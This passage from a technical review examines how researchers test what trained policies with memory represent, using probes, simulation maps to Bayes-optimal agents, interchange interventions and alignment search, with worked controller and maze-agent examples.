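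Allchin trained five networks on each of 153 new automata and found that average recovery, measured on the agents' own play, was below one half on 106 of them. On sequences of random symbols, the count rose to 112, with ten automata added and four removed. The ten had scored higher on the agents' own play because their agents spent most of their time in a few states, which made guessing easier. On a task in which a binary number must end up divisible by five, recovery fell from 0.48 on the agents' own play to 0.26 on random symbols. The effect was stronger for the point mass.

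Allchin also shifted the networks' activity along the probe's direction for a different state, and compared the effect with that of random shifts of the same size. In seven networks that had received extra training to predict the true state, the preferred action changed to the one that the automaton's rules predict in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts. In five networks trained from reward alone to end the sequence with 101, this happened in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random shifts, and two of the five were no different from random. The state was easy to decode in this task, but there is no sign that those two networks' actions depend on it.

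Known rules also let researchers calculate the least memory a policy needs to earn a given reward. For a task of counting in sevens over eight symbols, with the agent choosing 80% of the symbols, Allchin computed the best reward a policy can earn if it sees only the most recent ones. Seeing one symbol is enough for 71% of the optimum, two for 76% and four for 96%. A network that earns 90% may therefore be computing nothing more than a short rule that could be written by hand. Only a reward that stays above 96% would rule out every policy with a four-symbol memory.

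### Damaged agents can be easier to decode

Allchin also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on this counting task. Five of six runs came close to the optimum, and four of those then collapsed. In one collapsed run, the reward fell from 66% of the optimum to 6%, which is worse than random play, even as the accuracy of a linear probe for the hidden state rose from 0.38 to 0.78, where chance is below 0.2.

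Other results make these figures harder to interpret. The language model had scored 0.87 before any training on the task, so the collapsed version may only have regained some of what it started with. The change also depended on the type of probe. At the end of the log of symbols, a linear probe's score rose from 0.30 to 0.80, while the score of a probe with a hidden layer fell from 0.49 to 0.21. In a second collapsed run, both types of probe scored higher at that position than they had at peak reward.

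Hayes (2026), in *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, suggests that damage could make a policy easier to decode by collapsing its behaviour into a stereotyped way of failing. If an agent always ends up in the same corner, a probe needs very little information to predict its location. Hayes offers this only as a possibility, but the data do show that skill and decodability do not always fall together. The agents search a small grid for food while avoiding threats, and Hayes disabled parts of them, such as their memory of earlier steps. In 13 of 55 combinations of agent and damage, both the success rate and the probe's ability to predict success from early activity fell. In the other 42, at least one did not fall.

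A probe table from the same experiments includes something close to a hand-coded memory. The agents received the current observation and a "trace", a fading record of recent cues updated by a fixed formula. Hayes compared how well probes on different sets of numbers from early in a run predicted success later in the run. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

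| What the probe reads | Score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written trace | 0.841 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.760 |
| Observations | 0.757 |
| Core recurrent and spiking activity only | 0.660 |

Probes did only slightly better on the networks' internal dynamics than on the observations, and they did best on an untrained memory trace. The trace is not an independent baseline, though, because its contents depended on where the trained agents went. Hayes also wrote a greedy controller that follows the cues to food and avoids threats, but used it only to compare performance, as *Emergence of Maps* did with the Bug rule.

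### Entering a hand-coded controller in the table

Among these studies, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) comes closest to probing a hand-coded controller. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider mainly study trained networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, but they also set up a controller with no trained model to find out what probes can miss. It swings up a pole on a cart by planning with the simulator itself, and its internal state is the true state of the cart and pole. When they added noise to the planner's predictions, its reward fell, but the probes still read the state with an R² of 1 because that state had been written in. Such a score can serve as a ceiling for the probe, but it doesn't show that the controller predicts well or even uses the variable. A hand-coded controller is more informative about quantities that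 its designer did not write in, such as the push in the integral controller.

Even the ceiling on probe scores depends on how the controller stores its variables. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through an invertible nonlinear function, which changes the coordinates but keeps all the information. A linear probe then scored poorly even without noise, while a nonlinear probe still scored 1.

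Researchers also have to decide which of a program's variables count as its activity. In the point-mass controller, a researcher who records only u gets a score for position anywhere between 7.6% and almost 100%, depending on the data. A researcher who also records the term 10x before the program adds it to 11v gets 100% every time. A reasonable rule is to count only what the controller carries from one step to the next, since this corresponds to the hidden state of a recurrent network. Under that rule, the point-mass controller would have no activity and score zero. Researchers should choose a rule before they see the scores, because a program has so many intermediate values that some selection of them will nearly always give the desired answer.

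The number of variables a probe can read also affects its score. Testing on new runs stops a probe with many inputs from scoring well by fitting noise, but a network with 128 units still gives the probe 128 functions of the observations to combine, while the integral controller gives it one number. Li and colleagues suggest passing the input through a random function with as many outputs as the network has units and probing the result. The network's activity can also be reduced to fewer variables. Hayes kept the 16 main directions of variation in one recurrent agent's activity, and the score for predicting success fell only from 0.715 to 0.706.

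A more direct solution is to give every probe both the observation and the activity, and report the gain over a probe given the observation alone, so that the result excludes what the sensors already report. For the point-mass controller this gain is zero on any data, because u is a linear function of the observation. In the earlier example with gusts, the gain is 2 percentage points for the integral controller's memory and 38 for the rewritten version's.

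The controllers will also visit different states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoided this problem by testing three families of trained models on the same 1,000 recordings of a random policy that covered a wide range of states. Shared recordings are less suitable for a controller whose memory depends on its own actions, such as the integrator. A table should therefore give scores for both each controller's own runs and the shared recordings. A large difference between the two is a finding to explain.

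For the drone, a fair table would have rows for the trained policy, a set of untrained copies, the integral controller, and the observations alone. The observations need two versions, one with only the present observation and one with a window of past observations and actions. Each row for a controller should state how many variables the probe reads and how well the controller flies, so readers can spot a high score that comes from a stereotyped failure. The columns would give the probe's score on new runs in steady and gusty wind, its score on shared recordings, and its gain over the observations. For any quantity the trained policy is supposed to use, the table should also give the effect of editing the activity along the probe's direction, next to the effect of random edits of the same size.

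Researchers could use such a table to answer some questions before training a network. If the sensors are exact, the row for the window of observations and actions will show a perfect score for the latest gust, so a high score for the trained policy would be unremarkable. If the sensors are noisy, a short window no longer gives the gust exactly, and a memory that averages over many steps could do better.

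## Mapping a learned state onto the exact solution

A probe reads one chosen quantity from a network's memory. For a few tasks, researchers can compare the whole memory with a known answer, because they can derive both the best possible behaviour and the least an agent must remember to achieve it. Suppose an agent must state the probability of heads before each flip of a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The optimal agent keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1. It adds 1 to α after each head and 1 to β after each tail, and gives α/(α + β) as the probability of heads. After two heads and a tail, in any order, α is 3, β is 2 and the prediction is 0.6. These counts are sufficient statistics, meaning that no other detail of the past flips would improve the prediction.

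*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared optimal agents of this kind with trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks. In ten, the network had to predict the next observation, such as a coin flip or a number drawn from a bell curve. In the other four, called bandit tasks, it repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with newly drawn probabilities, so a network could do well only by learning from that episode's observations.

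The networks had a recurrent LSTM layer between two ordinary layers, with 32 units in each layer for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two numbers per unit, so the internal state had 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. The optimal agents needed between two and four numbers. For example, when slot machines either pay or don't, the optimal player counts the wins and losses on each machine. It then chooses using Gittins indices, which are precomputed scores that combine a machine's likely payoff with the benefit of learning more about it.

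The researchers trained ten networks on each task, and the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. But similar behavior doesn't establish what the networks stored, as the two versions of the integral controller showed.

### Simulation in each direction

To compare the memories, Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test from computer science. It treats each agent as a machine with one rule for its next state and another for its output. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ from N's states to M's states meets two conditions:

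- *Transitions:* if an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- *Outputs:* for every input, N in state s and M in state φ(s) give the same output.

For example, a program could store the full list of flips and count the heads and tails each time it makes a prediction. The optimal agent simulates this program, with φ doing the counting. The list heads-tails-heads maps to (3, 2), another head lengthens the list and raises α to 4, and the two machines' predictions always agree. The program does not simulate the optimal agent, because φ would then have to turn (3, 2) back into a list, and three different lists have two heads and a tail. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

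With neural networks, the test can only be approximate. The researchers gave both agents the same inputs. In the bandit tasks, the trained network made the choices, and the optimal agent received those choices and their payoffs. The researchers reduced the network's state to its main directions of variation, keeping one for each number in the optimal agent's state. In the trained networks, these directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance. They then trained φ, a small network with three hidden layers, on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500.

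They measured the match in two ways. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the mapped states and the second agent's actual states. For the output dissimilarity, they put the second agent into the mapped state and compared its output with the first agent's output.

### Distinctions that the optimal agent discards

Mapping from the network to the optimal agent worked well, with low state and output dissimilarity on almost every task. Mapping in the opposite direction often gave substantial output dissimilarity.

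Mikulik and colleagues think that the networks keep distinctions that the optimal agent discards. The optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different ones. A map from the optimal state must return a single network state for both. The midpoint between the two minimizes the squared error, but the network may never occupy that state and may not predict 0.6 from it. Sequences of 20 flips have 1,048,576 possible orders but only 21 possible counts of heads, so a network could keep many distinctions that the optimal agent doesn't. Training scores only the network's predictions, so it doesn't directly penalize keeping the order of the flips.

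The procedure itself may cause some of the error. To put a network into a mapped state, the researchers use φ to set the components along its main directions of variation and set all other components to their averages. If the small variation this removes affects the output, the result will be wrong even if φ is perfect.

Extra distinctions in a controller's state don't show that it was trained either. A person wrote both the original integral controller and the rewritten version, yet when the original has z = 0, the rewritten version may be storing the action and observation u = 0 and x = 0, or u = −0.4 and x = 1. We can therefore compute z from the stored action and observation, but we can't recover them from z.

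Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-way test on a wider range of tasks in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. In one task, the agent must open one of two doors. One door hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, but what it hears is sometimes wrong. The sufficient statistic is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. In another task, the "oracle" bandit, one arm gives a small reward but reveals which of ten others gives the largest.

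Each network had a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow layer of 4 to 16 units. The researchers trained some networks on reward alone. In others, the recurrent and narrow layers learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network learned to act on their output. The table gives state dissimilarities, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Reward only, recurrent layer to optimum | Reward only, optimum to recurrent layer | Reward only, optimum to narrow layer | Predictive, optimum to narrow layer |
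|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 1.19 | 11.43 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accurate hearing | 0.03 | 35.44 | 7.10 | 2.30 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.51 | 53.72 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

The first column of errors is in the optimal agent's units and the others are in the network's, so the columns are only loosely comparable, but the asymmetry that Mikulik and colleagues found appears in every row. A narrow layer alone didn't remove it, but adding predictive training nearly did. This makes sense because the predictive networks also had a penalty on how much each new observation changed the narrow layer's contents, which somewhat discouraged storing irrelevant details.

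Kuo and colleagues argue that a closer match to the optimal state also helps an agent cope with new conditions. When they raised hearing accuracy from 70% to 80% without retraining, the predictive networks averaged −15.9 and the reward-only networks −25.6. However, the reward-only networks were already worse at 70%, where only the predictive networks had come close to the optimal return.

### The reservoir effect

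In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues often found no significant difference in state dissimilarity between trained and untrained networks. They attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to reach a different state for each input history, so its state is an uncompressed record of that history. The map φ is flexible enough to learn to count wins and losses from that record, which the network itself was supposed to learn to do.

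The output dissimilarity detects this. Suppose one machine has won eight times out of ten and the other twice. φ recovers these counts from the untrained network's state, and the optimal agent placed in the mapped state picks the better machine. The untrained network chooses arbitrarily, so its output differs from the optimal agent's. A low state dissimilarity therefore shows only that the network's state contains the counts, and the output dissimilarity is needed to test whether the agent acts on them.

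But this safeguard works only because nobody has trained the output layer. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained only the output layer of random networks. Their networks predict reward and take no actions. The task imitates an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and, on 90% of trials, received a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The optimal solution is a belief, a list of the probabilities of 25 hidden states given everything observed so far. With suitably scaled random weights, the networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones. Such a network could also pass the output test, although training on the task did not shape its memory.

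A linear probe explained 67% of the variance in the beliefs from fully trained networks, and 41% from ordinary untrained ones. The two kinds differed most reliably in how their activity changed over time. If no reward comes, the optimal belief returns to its resting value about 15 time steps after the odour, because by then the reward must have been omitted. The trained networks settled at roughly the right time, whereas the best random networks took around 200 steps. This comparison doesn't use a learned map from network activity to beliefs, so the result can't come from computation done by the map.

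Hennig and colleagues also found that networks with only two units could predict reward accurately, even though probes recovered the beliefs from them much less well. The full belief is enough for any task in the same environment, so it can contain far more than a single task needs. A learned state can therefore differ from the belief by keeping extra information or leaving some out, and the agent may do equally well in both cases.

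### Shared information in bits

A learned map can also fail because it isn't flexible enough. Mutual information avoids committing to a particular kind of map. For a hidden state h and a belief b, it is the average of

log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h)·p(b))],

which is zero if the two are independent and counts, in bits, how much knowing one tells about the other. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tracked this quantity while recurrent networks learned to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Exact calculation is impractical for such networks, so they trained another network to find a lower bound.

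One of their tasks is a T-shaped maze. At the start of a corridor 50 squares long, the agent sees a sign indicating whether the treasure is up or down from the junction at the far end. In the deterministic version, the belief always settles on the true state. There are 102 non-terminal states, so a hidden state can share at most log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits with the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Shared information and return rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

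An agent that can recognise the junction doesn't need those 5 bits to act optimally in the maze. A hand-coded rule can store the sign, walk to the junction and turn the right way. It earns the maximum reward with a memory that shares exactly one bit with the belief. The networks probably stored more because they were trained to estimate the long-run reward, which depends on the distance to the treasure. Lambrechts and colleagues note that this estimate generally takes a richer memory than acting optimally does.

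The researchers then added variables that were irrelevant to the task, which drifted at random and which the agent observed through noisy readings. As training went on, the hidden states shared more information with the belief about the relevant variables and less with the belief about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the network still shared more bits with the irrelevant part at the end of training, because there was more to know about it. Whether shared information rises or falls during training is therefore better evidence of what the task rewards than the amount shared.

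These results qualify the reservoir effect. An untrained network that kept a perfect record of its inputs would have scored the maximum from the start, since the belief is a function of that record. The scores instead rose during training, most likely because random networks can retain information for the 20 steps of a bandit episode but not over a corridor of 50 squares. A program that stored the complete record would also score the full 6.67 bits without computing a belief.

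### Value gradients as an alternative to beliefs

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, propose a different target for the comparison. They argue that a policy's memory need not hold the whole belief, but only the part of it on which the best action depends. In optimal control theory, this is the co-state,

λ = ∇V(x),

where V(x) is the lowest total cost from state x onwards. Each entry of λ says how fast that cost would rise if one variable of the state increased slightly. If the action u changes the state at the rate g(x)u and costs ½uᵀRu in effort, the best action is u = −R⁻¹g(x)ᵀλ. A policy that knows λ therefore doesn't need to work out the future again.

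The co-state also follows an equation that is affine in λ, meaning a matrix times λ plus a term that doesn't depend on λ. Several modern recurrent networks update their hidden states by a rule of the same form, although LSTMs do not. Leeftink and colleagues prove that when a network of this type sees the full state, some choice of weights and initial hidden state makes its hidden state a linear transformation of the optimal co-state.

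This idea can't be tested on the linear-quadratic regulator. In the earlier example, the total remaining penalty is 2x², so the co-state is 4x, and a probe will always recover it exactly as well as it recovers the position. The researchers therefore used a nonlinear oscillator with two variables. The policy observes only one of them but has to bring both to zero. They computed 500 optimal trajectories numerically, ran the trained policies from the same starting points, and fitted a linear probe from 64 hidden units to the optimal co-state.

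The key check on a co-state probe is how well the true state alone predicts the co-state. On the optimal trajectories, a linear function of the state explained 87.0% of the variance in the co-state. Without this check, a probe score of 0.87 would have looked like strong support for the theory. The paper calls the figure a ceiling because it is the best score for a memory that holds only the state, so a network must exceed it to support the claim that it represents co-states. The researchers recalculated this ceiling for the states each policy visited. Of six types of recurrent network trained on reward alone, only one clearly exceeded it, by 0.049 in R². The LSTM fell short by 0.140, and the other four were within 0.024 of it.

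Leeftink and colleagues then added a training term that pushes the hidden state to contain the gradient of the network's own cost estimate. With this term, five of the six types clearly exceeded the floor, by 0.055 to 0.088. The term also improved returns on two simulated humanoid robots. The probes' improvement is not very surprising, since the network was trained for something close to what they measure.

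A score above the floor doesn't show that a network computes co-states. At any given time, the optimal co-state is a nonlinear function of the state, so a network that tracked only the state might score above the floor by representing it across 64 nonlinear units. The random-function baseline that Li and colleagues suggest would be a stricter test if applied to the true state.

### Having a map and computing the same way

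A successful map shows that one memory contains the information in another, but not that the agent arrives at its actions by the same steps. Mikulik and colleagues trained some networks without internal state, which reprocessed a window of recent inputs at every step. On some of the prediction tasks, these networks performed almost as well as the recurrent ones when the window was as long as the episode. The counts are a function of that window, so a map to the optimal state exists, even though these networks don't store counts and update them from step to step.

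Simulation in both directions is much stronger evidence, but even an exact two-way map can't show which variables an agent computes with. For example, a second optimal coin predictor could store the current prediction m and the total n = α + β instead of the two counts. After each flip, it adds 1 to n and then moves m towards the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) by 1/n of the difference. Each agent simulates the other perfectly. After two heads and a tail, the counting agent holds (3, 2) and the averaging agent holds (0.6, 5). If an experimenter then resets the first stored number to its starting value, the counting agent predicts 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, and the averaging agent predicts 0.5.

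Two systems can also produce nearly the same estimates through different computations. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) prove that a transformer can stay within any chosen error ε of a Kalman filter at every time step. Their construction computes one filter update for each of the last H time steps and averages the results, giving more weight to those that resemble the latest. When the recent updates are nearly identical, it weights them about equally, which a Kalman filter never does. The proof concerns what a transformer can represent, and they leave open what one would learn from data.

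A failed map can be more informative than a successful one. If a flexible φ with plenty of data can't recover the win and loss counts from a network, the network probably doesn't encode them, and comparing its output with the optimal agent's shows how much this hurts performance. If φ recovers the counts but the reverse map fails, the network stores something beyond what the task requires. An exact optimum lets us distinguish these cases, which a comparison of rewards would miss.

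Exact solutions like this can be computed for only a few tasks. If a drone's state had nine variables, for position, velocity and wind, and each could take ten values, the belief would be a list of a billion probabilities to update at every step. Finding the best action for every possible belief would be harder still. Linear systems with Gaussian noise are the main exception, because a Kalman filter gives the exact belief in any number of dimensions. A Kalman filter and an LQR could therefore serve as an approximate reference for a drone that stays close to level.

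Mikulik and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require either agent to be optimal, so researchers could use it to compare the blind navigator with a Bug rule. They could map the navigator's hidden state onto the few values the rule stores (a line, a distance and a flag), and then map those values back onto the hidden state. The reverse map would almost certainly fail, and the variation it left unexplained would be a first estimate of what the navigator remembers beyond those values.

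## Patching and other interventions

A probe or a map shows what a memory contains. To test whether a policy acts on those contents, an experimenter has to change the memory and see how the behaviour responds. The integral controller from the earlier example is small enough for us to work through such an experiment by hand.

### Swapping the integrator between two runs

Suppose the push is −0.2 and the controller has come to rest, so x = 0, z = −2 and u = 0.2. In a second run the push is 0.3, and z = 3 at rest. The experimenter copies this value of z into the first run, changes nothing else and lets the loop continue.

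| Steps after the swap | x | z | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.300 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 3 | −0.050 |
| 2 | −0.750 | 2.500 | 0.125 |
| 3 | −0.825 | 1.750 | 0.238 |
| 5 | −0.686 | 0.138 | 0.329 |
| 10 | −0.116 | −2.028 | 0.261 |

The action immediately jumps to −0.3, which would exactly cancel a push of 0.3 but adds to the real push. The object moves to −0.5 and then as far as −0.825. Meanwhile, the negative positions accumulate in z and the counter-push recovers. From step 12, the object stays within 0.04 of zero, and the intervention soon has no visible effect on its behaviour.

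A linear probe can read the push from z at rest, and the swap shows that the controller acts on z as if it were an estimate of the push. Researchers often take these two results together as evidence that a system represents something, but a two-line rule produces both here. Whether the integrator "represents" the push is partly a matter of definition. But if a trained drone policy passes the same two tests, that doesn't show it does anything more than an integrator.

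The result also depends on how long the intervention lasts. Holding z at 3, instead of setting it once, brings the object to rest at −1. The rewritten controller, which stores its last action and observation, responds to a single swap exactly as the original does, but holding its stored action at −0.3 leaves the object at −5. A single swap is a better way to compare the two controllers because it puts each in a state it could have reached on its own.

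### The same controller in other units

Now let the controller store y = −2z instead of z, and adjust the gain to match:

u(t) = −0.5x(t) + 0.05y(t), with y(t+1) = y(t) − 2x(t).

The modified controller acts exactly like the original, but its y settles at −20d, so a y of 3 stands for a push of −0.15. Copying a y of 3 from the original into this controller while the push is −0.2 changes the action only from 0.2 to 0.15, and the object never moves further than about 0.08. The patch seems to have failed, even though both controllers use their memory in the same way. Multiplying the 3 by −2 before inserting it restores the full effect.

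*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that a simple algorithm that exactly summarizes a system still does so when someone re-expresses the system in other variables, but this exactness doesn't determine where in the system each of the algorithm's variables is. In the rescaled controller, z can be in only one place, but a network with 128 hidden units could spread it over all of them at any scale, so it isn't obvious where to patch in a value from an analytic controller.

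Patching a value into the right place can still create activity that never occurs in normal operation. In the version of the controller with two counters, u = −0.5x − 0.05z − 0.05w, z and w are normally equal. If the experimenter swaps only z, the object drifts and returns to zero as before, but the counters stay 5 apart because both keep adding the same positions. If the controller also had a safety check that stops the motor when the counters differ by more than 1, the check would never trigger in a normal run, but the swap would trigger it. The experimenter would then see a large effect unrelated to how the controller normally resists a push.

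Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such unnatural states are common. Suppose a network's normal activity, plotted for two units, fills a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. They prove that swapping single coordinates must eventually produce a point outside the normal region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three popular methods of editing language models moved the activity measurably away from its normal range.

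Some of these departures are harmless because the later layers ignore the difference. Others work like the safety check. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which an edit produced the expected answer only by activating a unit that was inactive for every normal input. An edit can also appear to do nothing in one context but change the behaviour in another. Because nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far the edited activity falls outside the normal range and repeating the edit in several contexts.

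The feedback loop can also hide the effect of a patch. A competent controller corrects for the patch as it would for a gust of wind, so an experimenter who checks only where the object ends up will conclude that the patch did nothing. The memory transplant between blind navigators avoided many of these problems, but only because the second agent had trained with transplanted memories.

### Interchange interventions

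Researchers usually get around the problem of units by patching activations between two runs of the same network, using the simpler algorithm only to predict what should happen. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this kind of patching an interchange intervention.

With the integral controller as the simpler algorithm, the experimenter would run both the controller and the trained network twice, once with a push of −0.2 and once with a push of 0.3. Copying z from the controller's second run into its first gives an action of −0.3, which is the action predicted for the network. The experimenter then copies the part of the network's hidden state that supposedly plays the role of z from the second run into the first and records the network's action. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network's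 action matches the prediction. The standard score counts matching answers from a fixed list, so for continuous actions the experimenter has to set a tolerance, such as 0.01.

The difficulty is finding the right part of the hidden state to patch, as the hand-set network from the section on matching shows. It has two units, a = x + z and b = x − z, and its action is u = −0.3a − 0.2b. At rest, the units are at (−2, 2) under a push of −0.2 and at (3, −3) under a push of 0.3. Copying only a from the second case into the first gives an action of −1.3, and copying only b gives 1.2, both far from the predicted −0.3. The network does use z, but it represents z as half the difference between the units and x as half their sum. If the experimenter converts the units to x and z, replaces z with its value from the second case, and converts back, the action is −0.3.

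The function that does this translation is an alignment map. If A is the map and D is a matrix that selects the coordinates for z, the edited hidden state is

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D)·A(h_base) + D·A(h_source)],

where h_base is the state to edit and h_source is the state that supplies the new value. The inverse A⁻¹ has to exist, because the result must go back into the network.

For a real network, nobody knows the map in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the map by gradient descent. The method keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts the map, a rotation of the activity, until swaps through it produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes the method as "what-then-where" because the researcher first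 chooses an algorithm and then looks for it in the network.

The method also works on recurrent networks. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses symbolic programs as the simpler algorithms, trains each rotation on 10,000 interventions, and tests it on new ones. For LSTMs, the rotation acts on both vectors the network carries forward. An integral controller could replace the symbolic program.

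Alignment search trains the map to make the swaps succeed, whereas the two-way simulation tests of the previous section trained it to match the states of two agents. The accuracy also measures whether the swaps succeed, so a sufficiently powerful map might score well whatever the network does.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen. If the map can be any invertible function within each layer, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

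- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different activity for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

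Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activity and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, the inverse map can set the activity to whatever makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The network then contributes little more than a distinct code for each input and a way to produce each output.

The second assumption is doubtful for some policies with memory. An integrator ends in the same state for all histories with the same sum, and a recurrent policy may likewise discard most of the information about its past. The proof also concerns algorithms without loops, so applying it to a controller would require treating each time step as a separate stage. But the experiments show the problem arises in practice, even where the assumptions fail. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map.

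| Map | What it can do | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Select individual units | Each variable has its own units |
| Linear | Rotate the activity, then select coordinates | Each variable has its own linear subspace |
| Non-linear | Transform the activity with a reversible neural network | Neither of these |

In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output "true" if the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm compares the vectors within each pair, then compares the two results. In the trained network, the identity map generally did worst. The linear map did well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which would suggest that the results of the two comparisons are no longer separately available there. With the non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference between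 layers disappeared. The most complex map also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model has to continue with "Juana". Only the two larger models learned to do this. Yet with the non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all of the models, and alignment accuracy was 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. For the two smaller models, accuracy was lower after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% before training and throughout it.

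One algorithm for the vector task, which stores the first vector and computes everything else in a single step, scored about 50% with all three maps, probably because the reversible network was too small to learn the required function. The map for the language task failed on test sentences when their names differed from those in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

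### What restricting the map restores

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem that, if any map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. They compare it with Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, which also guarantees a structure without restricting the map that finds it. But they argue that a claim can be true in this sense and still explain very little. A good explanation predicts what a system will do on untried inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. By this standard, the map that failed on new names explained little. A similar test for the drone would train the map on pushes of up to 0.3 and test it on pushes of 0.5.

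Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones, which are much less able to construct the algorithm's intermediate steps themselves. In the largest language model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

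The restriction assumes that the network keeps each variable in its own linear subspace. Geiger and colleagues cite a counterexample in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so the same symbol at two positions lies along a single line. A linear map can't separate the two positions, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps could conclude that the network doesn't store them separately. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, and they expect the right restriction to depend on the kind of system and task. Policies with memory are often small recurrent networks, so they could also violate the assumption.

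A linear map can also recover a variable that the controller doesn't store. The rewritten controller has no integrator, but −10u(t−1) − 4x(t−1) always equals z, and swapping this combination changes the action exactly as swapping z would, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. The alignment correctly describes how the memory affects the actions, but not which numbers the controller stores. Sun and Toneva (2026) say in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that alignment with an algorithm is necessary but does not guarantee that the network implements it.

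Sometimes the data are at fault instead of the map. The memoryless rule u = −0.5x comes to rest at x = −0.4 under a push of −0.2, and at x = 0.6 under a push of 0.3. If the experimenter inserts the rule's position reading from the second run into the first, the action is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, which matches the prediction from the integral controller. The rule therefore passes the interchange test for a memory of the push, with the identity map, even though it stores nothing, because the push can be inferred from the resting position. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing pairs of moments when the object is in the same position under different pushes. The memoryless rule's activity is then the same in both runs, so the swap has no effect.

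A memoryless controller like this one would make a good baseline for alignment scores. A researcher could distil it into a network of the same size as the trained policy and run the same search on it. If the search finds a map that scores well, a similar score for the trained policy can't be evidence that the policy has memory.

### Edits inside a maze agent

Some studies avoid alignment maps by finding meaningful parts in the learned policy itself. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It studies a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, which other researchers had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

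About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By looking at the grids, the researchers found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity from other mazes and checked the agent's preferred move where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The 11% is a useful baseline because those swaps also brought in activity from another maze but did not change the cheese's location.

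The researchers could also often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze by setting the corresponding number in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. Control was partial, especially for places far from the route to the top right corner. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695 on a measure of how likely the agent was to walk straight to the chosen square. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

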